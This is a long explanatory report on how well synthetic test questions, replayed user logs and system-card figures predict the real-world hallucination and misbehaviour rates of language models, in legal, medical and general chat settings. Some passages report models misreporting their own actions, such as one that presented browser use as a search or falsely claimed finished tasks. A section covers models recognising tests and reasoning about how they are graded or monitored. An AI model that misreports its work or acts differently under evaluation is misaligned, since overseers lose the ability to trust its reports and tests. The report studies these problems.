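Tau measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports a tau of 0.82 between rankings of retrieval systems on real and generated queries when people judged which documents were relevant, and 0.86 when a model judged the documents for the generated queries. Tau fell to 0.16 when few documents had relevance labels. A benchmark that accepts only the passage behind each generated question may be closer to this last case, because other passages might answer the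 question equally well.

Generated queries can also imitate vague ones. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) concerns searches by people who remember something about an item but not its name. The team generated queries for the target articles of 100 original queries. The two sets gave similar search results, except that dense search did significantly better with the originals on one measure. Unlike a hospital that has not yet launched an assistant, the team knew what kind of query it wanted to imitate and had real examples to check against.

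Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, extended the comparison from search results to complete answers. They used four sets of human questions. Two came from users of internal chatbots at the software company Pegasystems, with 94 questions about a product called Launchpad and 99 about sales. The other two each had 100 questions from a public set about Wikipedia articles, one from SQuAD and one from ASQA. For each set, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions from a random sample of the same documents.

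The Pegasystems questions are authentic but not a random sample of use. An expert removed the Launchpad questions that seemed irrelevant or not sensible, and every question in the study had an answer in the documents.

In one experiment, van Elburg and colleagues kept the language model fixed and varied how much text it received. The four versions of the system got one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten, however poorly they matched the question. These versions ranked mostly the same on human and generated questions. Average tau was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 when they used a measure of similarity in meaning. Four versions form only six pairs, so reversing the order of one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

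Results on one measure, context precision, showed little agreement between generated and human questions, with an average tau of only 0.08. Context precision assesses whether the search puts relevant passages first. The first passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, but on most of the human sets a single passage often was not enough. This makes sense if GPT-4o wrote each question from one document and users had no document in mind.

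### Difficulty that reviewers overlook

Every system that van Elburg and colleagues tested in this experiment scored lower on human questions than on generated ones. This suggests that the generated questions were easier. The lower scores do not necessarily mean more false statements, because a refusal scored zero on all the quality measures.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested whether a model can write questions as hard as those people write from the same guidelines. They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage, and CondaQA tests whether a reader understands the implications of a negation. Paid crowdworkers wrote the original questions, so neither the original tests nor the synthetic ones contain authentic questions.

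The first prompts, which repeated the instructions for crowdworkers, mostly produced questions that broke the guidelines. The team then had the model write eight questions per passage and filter them. In the final samples, 88.7% of the DROP questions and 72.8% of the CondaQA questions were valid. To compare difficulty, the team kept only questions that one member judged valid and for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the answer.

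| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. All five models scored higher on the generated questions. GPT-4o's error rate on CondaQA was 30.2% with human questions and 15.9% with generated ones, so a developer using only the generated questions would have underestimated the error rate on human questions by nearly half. Llama 3.3, however, did worse on the generated questions under a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for four versions of the same passage. It scored 51.2%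 on the human set and 36.4% on the generated one.

The crowdworkers who wrote DROP had to write questions that an earlier model could not answer, and Gill and colleagues did not impose that condition on GPT-4 Turbo. This requirement made the human version harder, so some of the gap on DROP is not due to human authorship.

Expert review did not reveal that the generated questions were much easier for models. Gill and colleagues recruited 16 researchers in language technology to check human and generated questions against the guidelines. The researchers judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The lawyer who reviewed ClaimRAG-LAW could likewise confirm that a question made sense and that its answer was right, but not that the question was as difficult as one from a client.

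Human-written questions also vary in style. CondaQA's crowdworkers wrote longer questions than the model did, while the Warsaw students wrote much shorter ones. Instructing a model to write short questions might make its questions more like the students' but less like the crowdworkers'.

### Choosing between models

The five models ranked in the same order on the generated DROP questions as on the human ones, so a buyer could have used the generated questions to choose a model. The generated CondaQA questions would have misled a buyer, because GPT-4o came first on them but last on the human questions. Of the ten pairs of CondaQA model rankings, four kept their order and six reversed it, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.2.

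Van Elburg and colleagues found a similar problem in a second experiment, where they kept the search settings fixed and compared GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The models' rankings now often differed between human and generated questions, and tau was negative for some combinations of data and measure. Rankings also differed on faithfulness, the measure closest to hallucination, which assesses whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

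The researchers suggest that differences in style are the cause. All the versions in their first experiment used the same model and wrote in a similar style, so changing the questions affected them similarly. Different models respond differently to vague or open questions. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the generated questions because it wrote them. The experiment used too few models and questions (about 100 per set) to separate these causes.

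A hospital could reasonably use generated questions to decide how many guideline passages its assistant should receive, but it should not rely on them alone to choose between two vendors' models.

### Hallucination rates on legal questions

None of these comparisons measured hallucination rates directly, but *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) did. It tested systems on ClaimRAG-LAW and on 142 new questions, 71 about each law, that an independent lawyer wrote for the test. Neither set of questions came from users.

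Each system combines a language model with a search method, either BM25 or a dense method called E5. Six systems appear in both parts of the study. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or fails to support it, so some of these claims may be true.

| System | GDPR, generated | GDPR, lawyer | Civil code, generated | Civil code, lawyer |
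|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 25.4 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 25.4 |

Seven of the twelve rates are lower on the lawyer's questions and five are higher, so no single correction factor would turn one set of results into the other. The rate for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code quadruples, while the rate for E5 with GPT-4 on the GDPR falls by almost four-fifths.

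Small samples probably don't explain the two largest changes. The 8.3% is 14 answers out of 168, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%, and the 33.8% is 24 out of 71, with an interval of about 24% to 45%. For E5 with GPT-4 on the GDPR, the intervals are about 14% to 27% and 1% to 12%. Many of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

The mix of question types does not fully explain the two largest changes. False-premise questions make up about 37% of the lawyer's GDPR questions and 44% of the civil code ones, compared with 5% and 3% in ClaimRAG-LAW. But when only general research questions are compared, the rate for BM25 with GPT-5 still rises from 10.2% to 30.8% on the civil code, and the rate for E5 with GPT-4 still falls from 20.6% to 0% on the GDPR. If the lawyer's civil code questions had the same mix of types as the benchmark, the rate for BM25 with GPT-5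 would still be about 35%. The remaining difference must come from the questions within each type or from how the checker marked the answers.

Das and colleagues conclude that the ranking of systems is consistent across the two sets. They do not report a rank correlation, but their figures are enough to calculate Kendall's tau. Six systems form 15 pairs. On the GDPR, eight pairs keep their order, five reverse it and two involve ties, so tau is 0.2. On the civil code, 11 pairs keep their order, three reverse it and one involves a tie, so tau is 0.53 (0.55 adjusted for ties). If the rankings were random, tau would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the GDPR result could easily be due to chance and the civil code result is only suggestive.

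Part of their conclusion holds up. On the lawyer's questions, the systems with Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest model here, have the two highest rates for the GDPR, and the highest and joint second-highest for the civil code. The ranking of the GPT systems is much less stable. BM25 with GPT-5 has the lowest rate on the generated civil code questions but shares the second-highest rate on the lawyer's. A law firm that chose it based on the benchmark would have had four times as many faulty answers to the lawyer's questions as with E5 and GPT-4.

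Those figures are less convincing because the study's measures are inconsistent. Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which counts only answers with a contradicted claim. Every contradicted claim also counts as a hallucination under the ordinary definition, so the strict rate should never exceed the ordinary rate. Yet for E5 with GPT-4 on the lawyer's GDPR questions, the ordinary rate is 4.2% and the strict rate is 18.3%. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the generated civil code questions, the ordinary rate is 8.3% and the strict rate is 16.6%. The two largest changes in the table each involve one of these suspiciously low ordinary rates.

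The strict rates change less. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate rises from 16.6% to 19.7%. For E5 with GPT-4 on the GDPR, it rises from 11.4% to 18.3%, although the ordinary rate falls. Rankings by strict rate also agree better, with a tau of about 0.6 on each law after adjusting for ties. The strict rates therefore support Das and colleagues' view of the rankings more than the ordinary rates do. However, the checker used to calculate these rates is poor at recognising contradictions, so the agreement may partly reflect repeated marking errors.

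Answer length also complicates the comparison. BM25 with GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer on the generated GDPR questions and 5.2 on the lawyer's questions. The share of claims that were hallucinated was 1.5% on the generated questions and 7.2% on the lawyer's, while the share of answers containing a hallucination was 20.1% and 22.5%. The generated questions therefore gave a rate per answer close to the lawyer's, but understated the rate per claim by a factor of nearly five.

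Hallucination rates within ClaimRAG-LAW also vary with whether a question is labelled as a citizen's or a legal expert's. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 80.0% of answers to citizen questions and 26.2% of answers to expert questions. BM25 with GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 2.9% for citizen questions and 11.7% for expert questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the reviewing lawyer judged which label applied, so these rates do not show how either system would perform with actual citizens.

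### Simulated users and recorded questions

Generated tests of longer conversations also need follow-up questions, which a language model asks in HalluHard. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,856 conversations between a simulated user and an assistant with 2,124 conversations by 146 people. The researchers assigned everyday tasks (planning trips and meals, choosing gifts and learning skills), so the people were not pursuing their own needs.

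The simulated users wrote about 178 tokens per turn, while people wrote about 37. The simulated users gave the assistant purely positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and usually promised to follow its advice. Users like these would rarely object to an answer, so a test that relies on them would miss errors that objections provoke.

The assistants hallucinated significantly more often in conversations with people than with simulated users. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people's requests for details that the assistant could not know, such as a particular weather forecast or the web address of a course. Two other differences could also have contributed. Participants marked hallucinations in their own conversations, while outside annotators marked the simulated ones. The people talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked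 only to GPT models. The experiment is a reason to check simulated users against real ones, but it doesn't show how to correct the results of legal or medical tests.

The most useful study would give one legal or medical system both synthetic questions and a random sample of questions from its own logs, then grade all the answers the same way. A search of research preprints found no such study, although medical or legal journals may contain one. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 recorded exchanges with general chatbots, but its dataset has no synthetic questions for comparison.

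A Korean finance study, *K-FinHallu* (2026), comes closer. It presents a benchmark into which researchers inserted different types of hallucination in balanced proportions, and it reports a field test of a deployed financial chatbot. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 chatbot answers as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of these and found hallucinations in 224 (51.6%). Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinated answers, or 21.9% of the 2,265.

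The types of hallucination in the benchmark also appeared in real use, but in different proportions. The researchers describe their benchmark as a stress test that does not reproduce any particular service. They did not measure the chatbot's error rate on synthetic questions, so there is no synthetic rate to compare with the 21.9%. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison for the same conversations, because the conversations are proprietary and only the totals are public.

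## Do recorded user conversations predict error rates better?

The studies of generated questions had no error rates from practice to compare their estimates with. Companies that run chatbots can make this comparison because they keep logs of what people ask and can grade a new model's answers after release. In June 2026, OpenAI described a forecasting method called Deployment Simulation, which gives recent user conversations to an unreleased model and counts how often its replies fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

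### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes a reply, under conditions as close to ChatGPT's as the researchers can manage.
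3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A model judge with fixed instructions marks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge marks a sample of the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the sample is random, nobody has to estimate the shares w in the formula for R.

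Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release and revised them after release, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the real rates.

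The ChatGPT sample excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, and every conversation with an attached file. It therefore omits law firms with enterprise accounts and conversations in which patients upload blood tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, report results on Challenging Prompts. These are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine of the 20 categories. With three new models and nine categories, each method made 27 predictions of whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in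 7 (54%). Across all 27, Deployment Simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer on that test, so it predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation is right in 9 out of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Ten cases are too few to show that this difference is more than chance.

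Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting a direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. For a misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

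The simulation barely beat a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and the team's preplanned statistical test showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

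Across all three new models, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any forecast will correlate well if it reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, calculations from the published rates show that the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with 0.87 for the previous model's rates. A hospital that has already audited its assistant may therefore learn little from a simulation before a minor update. It would learn more when it has no earlier rate, or when the new version behaves very differently.

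To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept users' questions the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and with a perfect one, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the simulation software and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

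Tools such as web search are harder to reproduce because their results change. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second language model imitated the tools. A judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. Testing a legal research tool this way would need particular care. If the imitated case-law database returned plausible judgments that do not exist, the tool would cite them, and the error count would include errors caused by the simulation.

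### Factual errors in the forecasts

None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual errors. The closest, "fabricated facts", applies when a model presents information as true although its written reasoning indicates that it is not. A wrong dose would not count if nothing in the model's reasoning suggested a problem. Several related categories cover misleading statements about the model's knowledge or actions. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

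| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| False claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

The forecast correctly predicted a threefold rise in invented tool results. This is encouraging for retrieval systems, whose answers may describe results the search never returned. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and the previous model's rate would have been a much better predictor. An early version of the analysis obscured this because someone had copied the GPT-5.2 rate as 74 instead of 267.7.

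Fabricated facts are also far rarer than factual errors in general. Aigazine reports major errors in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses, about 22 times the model's rate of fabricated facts. Forecasting the 5.8% by replaying conversations would require a judge that checks claims against outside sources. It would need far fewer conversations than forecasting fabricated facts, because a random sample of 2,000 answers can measure a rate near 5% to within about one percentage point. Williams and colleagues' results suggest such a forecast is feasible, but they do not show how accurate it would be.

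### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Its error rate on the test would then be misleading even if the questions covered the right subjects in the right proportions. The test could understate hallucinations if the model checks its sources more thoroughly than usual, or overstate them if the model guesses more often because many tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

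Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% in each of six groups of conventional tests. It recognised the tests from exam-style wording and requests for a file with a telltale name. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

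A model that can recognise a test when asked may not react to one unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight, such as how the answer will be graded or monitored. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. The rates were 62% and 76% in tests designed to tempt the model into scheming or cheating, but only 1.5% and 0.8% on two question-answering tests, the AIME mathematics competition and a private OpenAI set.

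Hallucination tests are much more like those last two than like the scheming tests. On this evidence, GPT-5.2 could easily recognise bar exam questions as a test but would seldom reason about that while answering. Test detection is therefore a smaller worry for factual benchmarks than the choice of questions. The evidence is incomplete, because a model could respond to exam-style wording without mentioning it in its reasoning, and newer models may react differently. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one of the limits on its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

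### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators cannot sample ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of the three newer models.

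Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Evaluators outside OpenAI also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When the judge could not see this reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

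A forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 is tolerable for something that happens once in 10,000 replies, because even the order of magnitude is useful there. The same error is a bigger problem for hallucinations. If a medical chatbot hallucinates in 5% of its answers, the forecast would be about 2% or 12%, and a hospital might approve the chatbot at 2% but reject it at 12%. Forecasts may well be more accurate for common errors than for rare ones, but nobody has tested this for hallucinations with WildChat.

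Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models and found that 95% of WildChat's forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories, including fabricated facts, that they associate with tool use and longer tasks. WildChat's conversations are a poor match for such work because about two-thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

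WildChat may be better suited to comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in entirely synthetic conversations. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

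This is some of the best evidence that synthetic and recorded conversations can rank models alike. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for two competing products of similar age, because newer models do better in both rankings and general progress could produce most of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the models' names from release dates on Anthropic's chart. Neither ranking was checked against misbehaviour in the other companies' products, whose logs OpenAI does not have.

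### Factual errors on benchmarks and in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) offers the most direct comparison for ordinary factual errors. It reports the same models' error rates on public benchmarks and on prompts chosen to represent ChatGPT conversations. The benchmarks include LongFact, a set of questions written by a language model that ask for detailed answers about concepts or objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. The rates below are the share of claims that were wrong when the models could browse the web.

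| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore | ChatGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

These figures match the card's statements that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on the benchmarks and had a 65% lower rate on ChatGPT prompts. (That 4.5% appears in both rows is a coincidence.)

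The benchmarks ranked the two models correctly but understated both error rates and exaggerated the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. The newer model's error rate was about a sixth of o3's on the benchmarks but about a third on ChatGPT prompts. A correction based on o3 would not have worked either. o3's error rate was about 2.5 times as high on ChatGPT prompts as on the benchmarks. Multiplying gpt-5-thinking's average benchmark rate by 2.5 gives about 2.1%, less than half the 4.5% OpenAI measured on ChatGPT prompts.

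Some of the gap may come from marking, because the card describes two procedures. For the benchmarks, o3 listed the claims in each answer, checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure, so it also marked its own answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to look for major and minor errors. Human reviewers agreed with that grader on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader usually found more errors than the humans did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

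The error rate per response depends heavily on what counts as an error. According to OpenAI's chart, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses to ChatGPT prompts contained a major error, compared with 22.0% for o3. An average gpt-5-thinking response had 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of claims were wrong, so there was roughly one wrong claim for every three responses. Most of those errors must therefore have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same responses.

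A later measurement of the same model, in Aigazine's December 2025 account of the GPT-5.2 system card, puts GPT-5 Thinking's error rate at 1.1% of claims, with a major error in 7.3% of responses. The claim-level rate had apparently fallen by three-quarters in four months while the response-level rate had risen by half, so the prompts, the grader or the settings must have changed. Rates from different system cards are therefore not comparable, even when both describe ordinary ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports at least one error in 6.2% of responses to anonymised ChatGPT requests, with reasoning at its maximum setting. This is slightly above Aigazine's figure for that model.

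### Medical, legal and financial prompts

One absolute rate exists for legal subjects. Gend's *GPT-5.2 System Card Explained* reports that fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect with browsing in each of five domains, including legal and regulatory questions. HalluHard reports a rate of 35.6% for the same model on legal questions, also with web search. A law firm's own rate could lie anywhere between the two.

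OpenAI mostly reports its later results for high-stakes subjects as reductions. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update, compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: one representing ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, one of conversations in which users had flagged an error, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

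GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. The card also charts absolute rates for these sets, but OpenAI warns that the values "do not reflect production prevalence".

A 60% reduction turns an error rate of 20% into 8%, and a rate of 2% into 0.8%. Without the starting rate, a hospital cannot tell which of these applies to it. Luna's results show that even the reduction may not hold elsewhere. An organisation that asks both high-stakes and everyday questions would see a reduction between 30% and 60%, depending on the proportion of each kind and how often the older model erred on each.

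In the GPT-6 Astra system card (September 2026), OpenAI reported factuality only on conversations that users had flagged. It counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. The second count is a sensible check on whether a known fault has gone away, but it is little help in estimating the overall error rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, again reports hallucinations on flagged cases. OpenAI can publish estimates for representative use, since its cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 do so for disallowed content.

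### Recorded questions that misrepresent use

Like flagged conversations, the recorded questions in AuthenHallu and HaluEval-Wild give a distorted picture of use. AuthenHallu, the dataset behind the 31.4% hallucination rate in 800 recorded answers, uses conversations from 2023 that were filtered by language, length and topic. The 31.4% therefore describes older models on the kinds of conversation that passed the filters. HaluEval-Wild also starts from real user queries but keeps only those that proved hard for a model.

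Comparing GPT-5.4's test results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts with its real-world rates, both reported by Williams and colleagues, shows how large the distortion can be.

| Category | Unsafe replies, Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies, real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
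| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | 0 |

Every prompt behind the second column came from real use, yet no single correction would convert those results into the real rates. The categories also rank differently. In the test, violent content appears more than twice as common as sexual content, but in real use it is about an eighth as common. OpenAI publishes these test results as "Production Benchmarks", a name that could easily mislead readers who overlook the company's warning that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

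Selected prompts can still track a change in behaviour. Before release, OpenAI tested GPT-5's main model for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, on messages that resembled ChatGPT traffic and could elicit a bad reply. The score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the test predicted the improvement well.

For the August 2026 update, by contrast, tests with simulated and real users gave conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the self-harm policy in 90.1% of its messages to adversarial simulated users, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. When OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Simulated users who press a model relentlessly may expose a weakness that real users seldom trigger,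 although a short trial could also miss a rare failure.

### Specialist questions and changing users

A random sample of general chatbot use contains few specialist questions. If one conversation in 500 were about a drug dose, a sample of 2,000 would include about four. Evaluators could oversample these conversations and correct for it, but they would need a way to find them in the logs and experts to grade the answers. Questions from doctors and lawyers at work are even rarer in OpenAI's data, which excludes enterprise accounts. Vendors of legal research tools hold more relevant logs but keep them private.

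Outsiders also cannot check a forecast made from private logs. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the judge's instructions and measured the rates after release. Registering the forecasts publicly limited its freedom to adjust them later, and Williams and colleagues disclosed corrections that made their own method look worse. A hospital with its own logs would be in a stronger position because it could replay its staff's questions and audit the answers itself.

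Replaying old conversations also keeps the older model's answers. The new model writes only the last reply, so this method cannot measure how its own early mistakes would affect later answers, as they did in HalluHard. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but it was studying the 20 categories of misbehaviour.

People may also ask a new model different questions, but a replay combines the new model's error rates with the old shares of each question type. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on every type of question at the first hypothetical law firm, where the overall rate was 4.7%. The new rates are 0.5% for look-ups, 4% for comparisons of cases and 20% for obscure points, so replaying the firm's old questions would forecast an overall rate of about 2.4%. If the lawyers come to trust the new model and ask harder questions, in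 the second firm's proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%, the real rate will be 5.8%, which is higher than before even though the new model is better on every type of question.

Williams and colleagues found only modest effects of this kind between successive GPT-5 models, and they caution against assuming the same after a large change in a model's capabilities. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

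## Why did two estimates for the same legal research tool differ so widely?

Vendors of legal research tools can test them on their customers' questions, while outside researchers have to write their own. In 2024 these two approaches gave different results for AI-Assisted Research, which Thomson Reuters sells to law firms on its research platform Westlaw. University researchers found that it answered 42% of their questions accurately, but Thomson Reuters put its accuracy at about 90%. The product has changed since then, so neither figure describes the current version. But the researchers published enough detail to check several explanations for the gap.

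### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools that use RAG: AI-Assisted Research, Lexis+ AI from the rival company LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's guides for practising lawyers. They also tested GPT-4 without access to any documents. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they could not later pick out the ones the tools got wrong. The questions fall into four categories.

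- **General legal research (80 questions)** covers bar exam problems, well-known legal rules and how one Supreme Court decision treated another.
- **Jurisdiction or time-specific (70)** covers points on which federal appeals courts disagree, recent changes in the law and the local rules of individual courts.
- **False premise (22)** includes a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.
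- **Factual recall (30)** asks for the author, year or citation of a decision.

All 202 questions are synthetic because the researchers took 40 unchanged from a bar exam course and an existing benchmark, and wrote or adapted the rest.

The researchers marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, even one that did not matter to the question, or if it was misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Only correct answers with suitable sources counted as accurate. The percentages below come from the study's published counts.

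| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate across all questions, but only because Ask Practical Law AI often failed to give a usable answer. When it gave one, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4.

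Westlaw also gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If false statements were independent and equally common per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate in the last column from 21% to about 31%. Length may explain some of the difference between the two products, but probably not all of it.

### The reply from Thomson Reuters

The study first appeared without AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawSites, a legal technology blog, reports that the company agreed to give access soon after publication and that the researchers then added the product to their results. They tested it in late May 2024.

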